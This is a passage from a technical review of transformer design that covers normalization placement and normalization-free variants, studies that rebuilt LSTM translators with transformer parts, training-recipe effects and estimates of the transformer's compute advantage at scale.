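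Editing experiments test the same idea by changing the model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) showed that altering the weights of one feed-forward layer could make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the layer where a fact appeared to be stored was a poor guide to which layer was best to edit. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

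The formula is also weak evidence, because it isn't specific to feed-forward layers. Gradient descent adds a series of outer products to a weight matrix, and fast weights are built the same way. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this to rewrite any linear layer trained by gradient descent as attention over its training examples. In 2019, Sukhbaatar and other researchers moved the feed-forward parameters into the attention layers as extra keys and values, which worked in practice. Feed-forward layers probably store much of a language model's knowledge, partly because they have so many of its parameters, but a transformer can store it elsewhere.

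### Normalizing before or after each sub-layer

Most later models moved layer normalization from after the residual addition to the input of each attention or feed-forward layer. With F for either kind of layer, the two forms are

Post-LN (2017): x_new = LayerNorm(x + F(x))
Pre-LN: x_new = x + F(LayerNorm(x))

A Pre-LN model has one more normalization at the end of the stack.

The choice between Post-LN and Pre-LN determines how directly the input reaches the top of the stack. Suppose the output of every F is as large as its input and unrelated to it. In Post-LN, each normalization then divides the sum by √2. The base encoder has 12 such steps, so the original embedding shrinks to 1/64 the size of the final vector. In Pre-LN, nothing rescales the embedding along the way, and it is still about 1/3.6 the size of the final vector.

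Earlier evidence favored normalizing first. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) compared five designs for image networks that used batch normalization. With 110 layers, the original design had an error rate of 6.61% on a standard set of small images. Moving both the normalization and the ReLU ahead of the weights lowered this to 6.37%. Normalizing after the addition, as the transformer later did, raised it to 8.17%, the worst result of the five. These three designs ranked in the same order with 164 layers. Image networks are different enough that this didn't settle which placement was better for translation, but the 2017 placement was not the obvious choice.

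Vaswani and his co-authors soon moved layer normalization to before each sub-layer, an arrangement known as Pre-LN. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong et al., 2020) lists tensor2tensor, the library in which the team had released its code, among the systems that implemented Pre-LN, and cites the team's 2018 paper on the library.

Xiong and colleagues also explained why the original placement needs learning-rate warm-up. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the weights, and the 2017 recipe raised it steadily over the first 4,000 steps before lowering it. On a small German-English dataset, a Post-LN transformer scored about 34 BLEU with this warm-up and 8.45 without it. With 500 steps of warm-up, it scored 31.16 at one maximum learning rate and 2.77 at twice that rate. A Pre-LN model reached about 34 with no warm-up.

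"On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture" explains the difference by the size of the gradients before training. The gradient that passes back through layer normalization is inversely proportional to the length of the input vector. In Pre-LN, every layer adds to the vector, so its squared length grows in proportion to the number of layers L, and the final normalization divides the gradients by roughly √L. In Post-LN, each normalization resets the length, so the gradients of the last layers stay large, and a high learning rate at the start can destabilize training.

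The proof assumes a single head, equal attention weights and random inputs, but measurements on more realistic models agreed with it. As Xiong and colleagues increased the depth from six to 14 layers in each half, the gradient of the last feed-forward layer stayed near 1.6 in Post-LN models and shrank in Pre-LN models. Post-LN models could also train without warm-up at a small constant learning rate, though much more slowly.

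This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since √L is only about 2.4 for six layers. Xiong and colleagues called gradient size one of the reasons. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) reports that an 18-layer Post-LN model failed to train even with the warm-up extended from 8,000 to 32,000 steps. It argues that Post-LN is unstable because small changes in the weights cause large shifts in the model's output.

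The same paper also found an advantage of Post-LN. Across 15 combinations of training settings on a small translation task, Pre-LN trained successfully every time. Post-LN failed in seven, but it beat Pre-LN in seven of the eight where it succeeded. These results suggest that Pre-LN is easier to train rather than better once trained. They may also explain why Post-LN, the 2017 placement, gave such good results with the learning-rate schedule the team had found. The NeurIPS reviewer who thought the schedule mattered a great deal was probably right, and the placement of the normalization was part of the reason it mattered.

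### Training without normalization

Most large language models now use RMSNorm, a cheaper variant that doesn't subtract the mean. Recent work asks whether transformers need normalization at all. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced every normalization layer with a function they call Dynamic Tanh:

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

The scale α is a single learned number per layer, and γ and β work as before. Unlike layer normalization, this function treats each entry of the vector separately and does not use a mean or standard deviation.

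The idea came from plotting the inputs of layer normalization against its outputs in trained models. For any one position, the plot is a straight line, because layer normalization only shifts and rescales the values. Positions with extreme values have a larger standard deviation, so their lines are flatter. In the deeper layers, the lines for all positions together form an S-shaped curve much like tanh. About 99% of the values lie in its nearly straight middle section, and the curve squashes the rest.

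Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-style language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. The final loss with DyT was within 0.01 of the loss with RMSNorm at every size, and the average scores on 15 tasks were identical to three decimal places. Most ablations use much smaller models, so this result is unlikely to be an artifact of small scale.

The replacement needed some tuning in language models. Zhu and colleagues added a learned scale after the embeddings and searched for good starting values of α in shorter runs. The best starting value for attention layers was 0.8 in the smallest model and 0.2 in the two largest.

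DyT appears to need the tanh, which squashes extreme values. When Zhu and colleagues kept α but removed the tanh, an image model reached 61.0% accuracy and then diverged, whereas it reached 82.5% with the tanh. They also tested two older methods that use careful starting weights instead of normalization. After a search for the best learning rate, these reached 77.2% and 74.1% on the same task, against 82.3% with layer normalization and 82.8% with DyT. A method that limits the size of the weights throughout training reached 82.5%, so squashing is not the only workable alternative to normalization.

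The learned α stayed close to one divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs throughout training, so DyT still does part of what normalization does. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm with a simplifying step and proposes a related function that handles outliers more like normalization does. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) searched many candidate functions and chose erf(αx + s), another S-shaped curve, with a learned shift s. It reports better results than layer normalization, RMSNorm and DyT on images, speech and DNA. It attributes the gains mostly to better generalization, because the function did not fit the training data more closely.

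Normalization may also matter more during training than afterwards. Zhu and colleagues describe a method by Heimersheim (2024) that removes the normalization layers from a trained transformer one at a time, with some further training after each removal.

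## Older translation models rebuilt with the transformer's parts and training recipe

The 2017 ablations never put recurrence back into the transformer, so they can't show how much of its lead over GNMT came from self-attention. Two studies from 2018 tested this by giving recurrent translation models the transformer's other parts and training methods. In both studies, these changes closed most of the gap without self-attention, and in one of them an LSTM model slightly outperformed the transformer.

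### From an LSTM model to a transformer

Domhan (2018), in *How Much Attention Do You Need?*, compared recurrent, convolutional and self-attention models in a single codebase. Every model had six encoder blocks and six decoder blocks, and used the same optimizer, label smoothing and rule for lowering the learning rate. Domhan trained each model three times with different random seeds and reported the average. He used three datasets: 5.9 million English-German and 4.5 million Latvian-English sentence pairs from the 2017 WMT workshop, and about 200,000 English-German pairs from TED talks. His base transformer scored 27.5 BLEU on the test where Vaswani and colleagues had reported 27.3, so he was not comparing the older models with a weak transformer.

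He started from an LSTM model with residual connections and a single cross-attention operation with one head. He then added the transformer's parts one after another. The last version before the transformer itself has an LSTM wherever the transformer has self-attention, and is otherwise identical. These are the BLEU scores:

| Model | WMT English-German | Change | WMT Latvian-English | TED English-German |
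|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM model | 23.8 | | 15.2 | 22.8 |
| + multiple heads | 24.4 | +0.6 | 16.0 | 23.7 |
| + position signal | 24.1 | −0.3 | not tested | 23.9 |
| + layer normalization | 24.0 | −0.1 | 15.2 | 23.7 |
| + attention after every decoder layer | 25.5 | +1.5 | 17.0 | 24.4 |
| + feed-forward layers | 26.7 | +1.2 | 17.8 | 25.1 |
| Transformer | 27.6 | +0.9 | 18.5 | 25.4 |

On the larger English-German dataset, the scores of repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.2 or less, so the three largest steps are very unlikely to be due to chance. Two of them come from repeated cross-attention and feed-forward layers, which GNMT lacked but ConvS2S or ByteNet already had in some form.

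The position signal slightly lowered the score on this dataset, which makes sense because an LSTM already tracks word order. The signal therefore explains none of the transformer's lead over recurrent models.

The gain from each change also depends on which changes were made before it. Multiple heads added 0.6 points to the English-German model with a single attention operation. Domhan also tried single-head attention after every decoder layer, which scored 25.2, and adding multiple heads to that model gained only 0.3. The gain from multiple heads also fell from 0.8 to 0.4 on Latvian-English and from 0.9 to nothing on the TED talks. Multiple heads and attention after every layer seem to overlap, probably because both let the decoder collect several kinds of information from the source sentence for each output word.

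Domhan's sequence covers only eight of the 64 possible combinations of the five additions and self-attention. For example, he never added self-attention to the plain LSTM model, so the 0.9 points are its contribution with the five additions already in place. It could have contributed more or less if added earlier.

Some of the 1.2-point gain from adding a feed-forward layer to every block may come from the larger model size. With vectors of width d, an LSTM layer has about 8d² weights, and so does a feed-forward layer with an inner width of 4d, so this step added about as many weights as all the LSTM layers had. The last step, replacing the LSTM layers with self-attention, is more impressive because a self-attention layer has only about 4d² weights, so the transformer beat the rebuilt LSTM model with fewer weights per block.

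### How much of the gap closed

The borrowed parts closed 2.9 points of a 3.8-point gap on WMT English-German, or 76%, measured from the plain LSTM model. But that model was weaker than a good recurrent translator of the time. Domhan also trained a stronger recurrent model with additive attention and input feeding, Luong and colleagues' technique of passing each step's attention result to the next step. It scored 25.5 with input feeding and 24.6 without. Measured from 25.5, the borrowed parts closed 1.2 points of a 2.1-point gap, or 57%.

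He repeated the exercise with convolutional models, which already had a position signal and attention after every decoder layer. One version used ReLUs and the other used gates, as ConvS2S does. The points closed without self-attention, out of the full gap to the transformer, were:

| Starting model | WMT English-German | WMT Latvian-English | TED English-German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 2.9 of 3.8 (76%) | 2.6 of 3.3 (79%) | 2.3 of 2.6 (88%) |
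| LSTM with input feeding | 1.2 of 2.1 (57%) | not tested | 1.9 of 2.2 (86%) |
| Convolution with ReLU | 3.0 of 3.7 (81%) | 1.0 of 3.1 (32%) | 1.7 of 1.8 (94%) |
| Convolution with gates | 1.8 of 2.6 (69%) | 0.4 of 2.5 (16%) | 1.0 of 1.1 (91%) |

These percentages depend heavily on the starting model, because a weaker one widens the total gap without changing the remainder, which is the gain from replacing LSTMs with self-attention. That gain is the more useful figure, and it was 0.9 BLEU on WMT English-German, 0.7 on Latvian-English and 0.3 on the TED talks.

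METEOR, which gives credit for matching synonyms and word stems, agrees with BLEU well enough that the result doesn't seem to depend on using BLEU. On METEOR, the LSTM model closed 79% of the gap from the plain start on WMT English-German, and 62% from the stronger start. The Latvian-English figure is 85%.

Feed-forward layers improved the convolutional English-German models the most. In the ReLU version, layer normalization raised the score from 23.9 to 24.3, multiple heads to 24.9, and feed-forward layers to 26.9. The gated version started 1.1 points ahead of the ReLU version but ended at 26.8. Gates no longer helped once the model had feed-forward layers, apparently because both add nonlinear processing at each position.

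Latvian-English is the exception. The rebuilt convolutional models stayed about two points behind the transformer there, while the rebuilt LSTM model came within 0.7. One possible reason is that six convolutional layers with a width of three let each position draw on only 13 tokens. Latvian has freer word order than English, so its translation may depend more on distant words, but Domhan did not test this explanation.

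### Replacing self-attention in one half at a time

The remaining advantage of self-attention came mostly from the encoder. Domhan started from the full transformer and replaced self-attention in the encoder, the decoder or both, leaving cross-attention and all other parts alone:

| Encoder | Decoder | WMT English-German | WMT Latvian-English | TED English-German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | Self-attention | 27.6 | 18.3 | 25.4 |
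| Self-attention | LSTM | 27.4 | 18.4 | 25.1 |
| Self-attention | Convolution | 27.6 | 18.0 | 25.4 |
| LSTM | Self-attention | 27.2 | 17.8 | 25.8 |
| Convolution | Self-attention | 26.6 | 16.8 | 25.7 |
| LSTM | LSTM | 26.7 | 17.8 | 25.1 |
| Convolution | Convolution | 26.9 | 16.4 | 25.3 |
| Self-attention | Nothing | 25.3 | 15.9 | 23.7 |

On WMT English-German, replacing self-attention in the decoder lowered BLEU by 0 to 0.2, and replacing it in the encoder lowered BLEU by 0.4 to 1.0. Latvian-English shows the same pattern, with losses of up to 0.3 for the decoder and 0.5 to 1.5 for the encoder. The transformer's Latvian score is 18.3 here and 18.5 in Domhan's other comparisons, so very small differences on that dataset mean little. On the TED talks, the models with an LSTM or convolutional encoder did slightly better than the transformer. Self-attention may need more than 200,000 sentence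 pairs of training data to give an advantage.

The two halves probably differ because they do different work. The encoder must relate each source word to words on both sides of it, sometimes far away, and self-attention can do this in one step. The decoder gets most of its information through cross-attention. It also needs information about the words it has already produced, which an LSTM or a window of 13 tokens can supply.

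Even a decoder without any such layer worked fairly well. Its only information about the translation so far was the previous word and the current position, yet it scored 25.3 BLEU, 1.5 points more than the plain LSTM model. On METEOR it scored slightly lower than the LSTM model, 43.1 against 43.3, so the two are best treated as about equal. Kaiser and Bengio had earlier found that a model whose output depended only on the previous word scored below 5 BLEU. Their model had no attention, whereas Domhan's decoder could read from the source six times for every word, which probably allowed it to determine from the previous word and the position how far the translation had progressed.

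Domhan also tested which encoder layer the decoder should read from. The simplest option, in which every decoder layer reads from the top encoder layer as in the 2017 transformer, scored highest at 27.6. Matching each decoder layer with the encoder layer at the same height scored 27.3, and matching them in reverse order scored 27.1.

### An LSTM model that matched the big transformer

Domhan's WMT models were small, with vectors of 256 entries. Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, ran a similar comparison at Google with models of up to 379 million parameters. The team had little reason to underrate either architecture, because it included six of the transformer's eight authors as well as Wu and Schuster, who had worked on GNMT.

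RNMT+, an LSTM model, has six encoder layers, all of which process the sentence in both directions. GNMT had only one bidirectional layer because it spread its layers over several GPUs. RNMT+ instead keeps the whole model on each GPU and uses more GPUs in parallel. Its decoder has eight LSTM layers. The lowest computes additive attention with four heads, and the result goes to every other decoder layer and the final softmax. Each LSTM cell includes layer normalization. RNMT+ uses label smoothing and a learning-rate warm-up from the transformer's training recipe. It has no self-attention and no transformer-style feed-forward layers.

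| Model | English-German BLEU | English-French BLEU | Parameters | Examples per second per GPU | Operations per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.67 | 38.95 | | | |
| ConvS2S | 25.01 | 39.49 | 263 million | 80 | 15.7 billion |
| Transformer (base) | 27.26 | 39.43 | 93 million | 160 | 6.2 billion |
| Transformer (big) | 27.94 | 40.73 | 375 million | 50 | 31.2 billion |
| RNMT+ | 28.49 | 41.00 | 379 million | 30 | 28.1 billion |

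RNMT+ improved on GNMT by 3.8 points on English-German and 2.1 on English-French, and it beat the big transformer on both. The GNMT scores come from the 2016 paper, but Chen and colleagues trained the other models themselves on the same data.

The transformer scores are lower than the 28.4 and 41.0 in the 2017 conference paper because Chen and colleagues averaged the scores of 21 consecutive evaluations of each model, did not average checkpoints, used a different scoring script, and left out a clean-up of the output text that would have added about 0.6 BLEU. RNMT+'s 28.49 is therefore comparable with the transformer's 27.94 but not with the published 28.4.

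The lead of RNMT+ is also less certain than it looks. The reported standard deviations, 0.05 for RNMT+ and just under 0.2 for the big transformer, measure how much the score fluctuated late in one training run, not how much it would change with another random seed. The leads of 0.55 and 0.27 points are similar in size to the variation between runs of GNMT, where the best of eight runs was 0.42 points above the average. It is safer to call the result a tie, which is still striking because a year earlier the transformer had seemed to beat LSTMs by more than three points.

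RNMT+ reached this level differently from Domhan's best LSTM model, which gained mostly from repeated cross-attention and feed-forward layers. RNMT+ computes attention only once per output word, though it sends the result to every layer, and it got its capacity from wide LSTMs and bidirectional encoder layers. Tang and colleagues' work on word meanings is consistent with both studies, since their recurrent model performed nearly as well as the transformer with the transformer's other parts added.

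### The cost of recurrence in GPU time

The comparison also helps separate savings in arithmetic from better use of the hardware, which the 2017 training figures mix together. Chen and colleagues reported the operations per example and the number of passes through the data that each model needed. RNMT+ took 24.6 passes on English-German and 8.5 on English-French, while the big transformer took 26.9 and 8.3. The two models therefore learned about equally fast from each sentence.

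Multiplying passes by operations per example gives a rough total that is 18% lower for RNMT+ than for the big transformer on English-German and 8% lower on English-French. This calculation counts only the forward half of each training step and assumes sentences of 50 tokens. By this estimate, the LSTM model needed no more arithmetic than the transformer to reach the same quality.

However, RNMT+ needed more GPU time than the big transformer. For English-German, it trained for 40 hours on 32 GPUs, or 1,280 GPU-hours, while the transformer trained for 48 hours on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. For English-French, RNMT+ took 3,840 GPU-hours and the transformer took 1,920. Each GPU processed 30 examples per second with RNMT+ and 50 with the transformer. The transformer also did slightly more work per example, so it carried out about 1.85 times as many operations per second.

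At this size, a well-built LSTM needed 1.7 to 2 times as much GPU time as the transformer, and the difference came from parallel processing. The 2017 paper's sevenfold reduction in compute was much larger, but it compared the smaller base transformer with the older GNMT. The base model also had the best trade-off between score and compute in this study, reaching 27.26 on English-German with 272 GPU-hours. Chen and colleagues did not report a small version of RNMT+, so we can't tell from their results whether an LSTM could have matched that trade-off. The gap between LSTMs and transformers may also change with more compute, but establishing that needs separate evidence.

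### Removing techniques from both models

Chen and colleagues then removed four techniques, one at a time, from each of their best models for English-French:

| Removed | RNMT+ | Transformer (big) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.00 | 40.73 |
| Label smoothing | 40.33 | 40.49 |
| Multiple heads | 40.44 | 39.83 |
| Layer normalization | Training failed | Training failed |
| Synchronous training | 39.68 | Training failed |

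In synchronous training, all GPUs finish their share of a batch before the model updates its weights once. In the asynchronous training used for GNMT, each GPU sends its update as soon as it is ready, often based on weights that have since changed. Switching to asynchronous training lowered RNMT+'s score by 1.3 points, the largest measured loss in the table. This loss is unrelated to the choice between LSTMs and self-attention.

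The three losses measured for RNMT+ add up to 2.55 points, more than its 2.05-point lead over GNMT on this task, even without counting layer normalization or the bidirectional layers. The techniques must therefore help more together than they would separately.

The results differ most clearly on layer normalization. Adding it to Domhan's LSTM model lowered the score by 0.1, while removing it from Chen and colleagues' RNMT+ made training fail. These results can both be right. Domhan's model was smaller and trained with a low learning rate, so it was stable without normalization, whereas Chen and colleagues had tuned their larger model and its faster schedule with normalization in place. They noted that a version without it would need other changes and new settings, but did not try to build one.

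### Mixing encoders and decoders

If self-attention matters mainly in the encoder, the best model might combine a transformer encoder with an LSTM decoder. Chen and colleagues tried both mixtures on English-French:

| | Transformer decoder | RNMT+ decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer encoder | 40.73 | 41.12 |
| RNMT+ encoder | 39.92 | 41.00 |

The transformer encoder outperformed the RNMT+ encoder by 0.81 points with a transformer decoder and by 0.12 with an RNMT+ decoder. The RNMT+ decoder outperformed the transformer decoder by 0.39 points with a transformer encoder and by 1.08 with an RNMT+ encoder. Averaged over the two orders of replacement, as in the Shapley value, the transformer encoder contributes about half a point and the RNMT+ decoder about three quarters.

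This agrees with Domhan's finding about the encoder and goes further on the decoder, where the LSTM was better. The evidence about the decoder is weaker, because both mixtures used the transformer's type of learning-rate schedule, which may have suited the weakest of the four models badly. The best mixture and RNMT+ also differ by only 0.12 points.

Larger combinations did better still. Placing four transformer layers on top of a trained RNMT+ encoder, whose weights stayed fixed, gave 41.67 on English-French and 28.62 on English-German. Running the two kinds of encoder side by side and joining their outputs gave 41.66 and 28.84. Both designs are bigger than either original model and reuse weights from earlier training, so part of the gain is probably due to size and extra training. They are early examples of models that combine recurrence with self-attention. The stacked version needed no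 position signal because the LSTM layers supplied the word order.

### The training recipe

The 2017 recipe included at least seven choices that would also have affected an LSTM model: dropout, label smoothing, warm-up, batch size, subword units, tied embeddings and checkpoint averaging. Vaswani and colleagues tested the effect of removing only dropout and label smoothing. The base transformer scored 25.8 on the development set, but 24.6 without dropout and 25.3 without label smoothing. Removing dropout lowered the score more than using a single attention head did.

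Neither loss is strong evidence about the transformer's advantage, because recurrent models can use dropout and label smoothing too. Luong and colleagues had used dropout in a recurrent translator two years earlier. Label smoothing came from image recognition, and in the experiments of Chen and colleagues it improved the LSTM model by 0.7 points and the transformer by 0.2. Comparing a transformer trained with label smoothing to an LSTM trained without it would therefore overstate the effect of the architecture.

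RNMT+ also became unstable without warm-up when trained synchronously, so the need for warm-up was less peculiar to the transformer than it had seemed. Domhan's transformer trained well without it. The recipe he describes starts at a low learning rate of 0.0002, about a third of the peak rate in the 2017 recipe, and multiplies it by 0.7 whenever progress stalls. This probably worked because his transformer normalized the input of each layer, an arrangement that Xiong and colleagues later found to be more stable.

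Transformer training could collapse if the learning rate was too high for the length of the warm-up. Popel and Bojar (2018), in *Training Tips for the Transformer Model*, trained the big model on English-Czech with one GPU. It trained normally with 16,000 warm-up steps and collapsed with 12,000. With 48,000 steps it started more slowly but caught up within hours. Learning rates from 0.05 to 0.25, in their software's units, gave almost the same quality, but training collapsed at 0.30. A longer warm-up prevented that collapse too. The range of good settings was wide, but a team that started outside it could easily have concluded that the architecture didn't work.

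Batch size had a surprisingly large effect on training time. On one GPU, Popel and Bojar's base model passed 18 BLEU in seven hours with batches of 3,000 tokens, but took about three days with batches of 1,500. Adding GPUs also enlarges the batch, which helped the big model beyond the gain in computing speed. With eight GPUs, the big model reached 25.6 BLEU in 40 hours, after 2.7 billion subwords of training text, while with two it took 203 hours and 4.6 billion subwords. With one GPU, it had not clearly reached that score after 25 days.

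Recurrent models of the period often used far smaller batches than the transformer. The systems in *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017) trained on batches of 60 or 80 sentences with at most 50 subwords each, or at most 4,000 subwords per batch, compared with about 25,000 for the 2017 transformer. RNMT+ used 4,096 sentence pairs per batch. Larger batches may therefore explain part of its success, though Chen and colleagues did not test batch size separately.

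Subword units, which split rare words into pieces, made a big difference to older systems. Denkowski and Neubig (2017), in *Stronger Baselines for Trustable Results in Neural Machine Translation*, took a plain LSTM translator with attention and changed only its training and vocabulary. The original scored 30.2 on German-English. Restarting the optimizer several times with smaller steps each time raised this to 31.6, and then replacing whole words with subword units raised it to 33.5. The total gain of 3.3 points is about the size of the transformer's lead over GNMT, but GNMT already used subword units, so they can't explain that lead.

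Tied embeddings use one matrix to look up token vectors and to compute the final probabilities. The 2017 transformer shares a single matrix between the source embeddings, the target embeddings and the output layer. With 37,000 tokens and 512 entries per token, this saves about 38 million weights in a model of 65 million. Vaswani and colleagues did not test the model without tying. The Edinburgh team tied its target embeddings to the output layer in the same year, so the technique was also in use in recurrent models.

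Vaswani and colleagues averaged the last five checkpoints of the base model and the last 20 of the big one. *Revisiting Checkpoint Averaging for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) found that checkpoint averaging gives a small but reliable gain in BLEU. The method probably accounts for a few tenths of a point in the transformer's main reported BLEU scores.

### Under-tuned baselines

These results fit a broader pattern in which old models improve a great deal once someone tunes them carefully. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used an automatic search over thousands of settings to compare the LSTM with two newer recurrent designs. One was the recurrent highway network and the other, called NAS, was itself the product of an automated search for better architectures. On the Penn Treebank, the perplexities of models with about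 24 million parameters were:

| Model | Published earlier | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM was last by a wide margin in the published ranking but came first after tuning. Melis and colleagues estimated that a difference of 1.0 is reliable in this setting, so the LSTM's final lead over NAS is just large enough to trust. Tying the embeddings improved the LSTM's result by about five or six points, far more than the choice between the three designs did. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), by a separate team, came to a similar conclusion at almost the same time. Its LSTM, which also used a standard cell and better regularization, reached 57.3.

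Melis and colleagues thought the older comparison had gone wrong because researchers tune their own new design more than the baseline, which is almost unavoidable during development. They saw little reason to think translation was free of this problem, and noted that checking would take much more computation there because the datasets are larger.

Denkowski and Neubig took four published improvements that all helped a basic LSTM translation system and added them to a stronger one, which already had subword units, better optimization and an average over three models. Only one of the four still helped on both language pairs they tried, by 0.1 BLEU on English-French and 0.7 on Czech-English. Another, adding word translations from a separate dictionary model, raised the basic Czech-English system by 0.5 BLEU but lowered the strong one by 0.3.

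The transformer held up much better than those four techniques, since it remained at least competitive after others strengthened the baseline. But the same bias could now work against the transformer. RNMT+ was the new design in its study, and Chen and colleagues chose its schedule, regularization and number of GPUs to suit it. For the transformer, they followed the latest version of its public code. Six transformer authors took part in the study, so serious neglect of the transformer is unlikely, but a small difference in tuning effort could still determine which model scored higher when the margin was half a point or less.

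Comparisons also depend on when training stops. Popel and Bojar pointed out that the 2017 paper gives the number of training steps but not how close the models were to their final quality. In their largest experiment, the transformer was still improving after a week on eight GPUs. A comparison after a fixed training time can therefore favor a model that learns quickly over one that would end up better.

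### Short sentences and a single task

All the translation experiments used single sentences, most of them short. In Popel and Bojar's English-Czech data, only 5.0% of training sentences and 9.1% of test sentences had more than 50 subwords. An LSTM can carry information across about 50 subwords fairly well, and its training can still use a GPU fully by processing many sentences in parallel. Neither 2018 study included texts of several thousand tokens, which would test an LSTM's memory and speed much harder.

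In translation, the decoder also has access to the source sentence at every step through cross-attention. Most later language models have only a decoder and no source sentence. In those models, self-attention is the only way information passes between tokens, and an LSTM in its place would have to keep everything it might need from the earlier text in a state of fixed size.

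## The compute advantage over LSTMs and how it grows with scale

The 2018 translation studies compared the transformer with well-built LSTM models at only one or two sizes, so they can't show whether the gap widens as models grow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both architectures at many sizes, though all were very small language models. Their LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach one level of performance, and the gap grew with scale. When they extrapolated to the compute used for 2023 models, the transformer's advantage was hundreds or thousands of times. The evidence that the advantage grows with scale is fairly strong, but its extrapolated size and the share due to self-attention are much less certain.

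### Compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute

The amount by which a new method reduces training compute is usually called its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Most estimates give a single number, which assumes the gain is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues instead define it as a function of compute, f(C). A model trained with the old method and compute C performs as well as one trained with the new method and compute C / f(C).

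The shape of f depends on how fast each method's loss falls as compute grows. For language models, the loss L usually follows a curve close to

L = E + A · C^(−a)

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The scaling exponent is a. Ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss, L − E, by 14% when a is 0.067 and by 19% when a is 0.093.

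If the new method follows L = E + B · C^(−b), setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is constant. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute, and the new method can be worse at small enough scales.

Estimates of the gains from better algorithms can also depend heavily on the level of performance chosen for the comparison. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed to train image classifiers every 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% and every 0.67 months for an accuracy of 88%.

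### Earlier estimates

The first estimates of the transformer's compute advantage came from published figures for training compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated that the transformer needed 61 times less compute to match the performance of a 2014 recurrent translator without attention, and 9 times less to match GNMT. Both comparisons are between whole systems, including their training recipes.

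Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used the table of training compute in "Attention Is All You Need" to estimate a compute advantage of 20 to 50 times. Neither end of this range is reliable. The lower estimate treats the base transformer as equal to the best older model on English-French translation, but it scored below both GNMT and ConvS2S. The upper estimate compares a single big transformer with an ensemble of ConvS2S models. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained models, which multiplies the training compute, usually for a modest gain in quality.

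Sanderson and colleagues also distinguished compute-independent advances, which help about equally at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. They classified the transformer as compute-dependent. They argued that self-attention has a high overhead in small models, and cited earlier work in which LSTMs were more efficient at small sizes. Their own experiments did not include an LSTM.

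Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, with 1,024 tokens of context. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of the context as well as transformers of the same size, but they did worse on later tokens, so they gained less from additional context. This is more direct evidence for an advantage of self-attention than the translation results, since these models have no source sentence. The measured gap also depends on the length of the texts.

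In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected published results for 231 language models, 103 of which they classed as transformers, and fitted a scaling law in which algorithms improve steadily with the year of publication. They estimated that the transformer lowers the reducible loss by 4.6%. Loss falls slowly with compute in their fit, so matching that improvement without the transformer would take 7.2 times as much compute (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7).

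That estimate barely changes with scale, from 6.6 at 10^22 operations to 7.2 at 10^25. However, the fit assumes that transformers and older models share the same scaling exponents, so it could not have shown a strong dependence on scale. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted held-out results about as well as their main version. Their data therefore don't show whether the gain is constant or grows with scale.

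In the same study, Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, which compounds to a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain this total. Ho and colleagues warned that no pair of models in their data showed a gain that large, and that the calculation ignores the possibility that some innovations help only at certain scales.

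### An LSTM and two transformers at many sizes

Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of language model on C4, a collection of web text, in sequences of 128 tokens. The first, a modern transformer, uses rotary embeddings, RMSNorm before each sub-layer, and SwiGLU, a gated feed-forward layer. The second, a 2017-style transformer, uses sinusoidal positions, layer normalization after each sub-layer, an older learning-rate schedule, and GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Both transformers are decoder-only. The third is a single-layer LSTM, trained with a recipe based largely on the tuned LSTM of Melis and colleagues.

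The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. All three kinds of model used the same data and tokenizer, and each had its own search for good learning rates. Gundlach and colleagues measured compute by counting operations, which leaves out the transformer's better use of parallel hardware. That benefit is part of the savings in the 2017 cost table and would add to any gain they found.

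They set the irreducible loss at 1.9 and fitted a curve to the lowest losses each kind of model reached:

| Model | Coefficient | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| 2017-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

Most of the change in exponent came from switching from the LSTM to the 2017-style transformer. The four later improvements together raised it by only 0.004. A modern transformer also had nearly the same exponent whether it was trained with AdamW, the usual optimizer for large language models, or with plain gradient descent and momentum.

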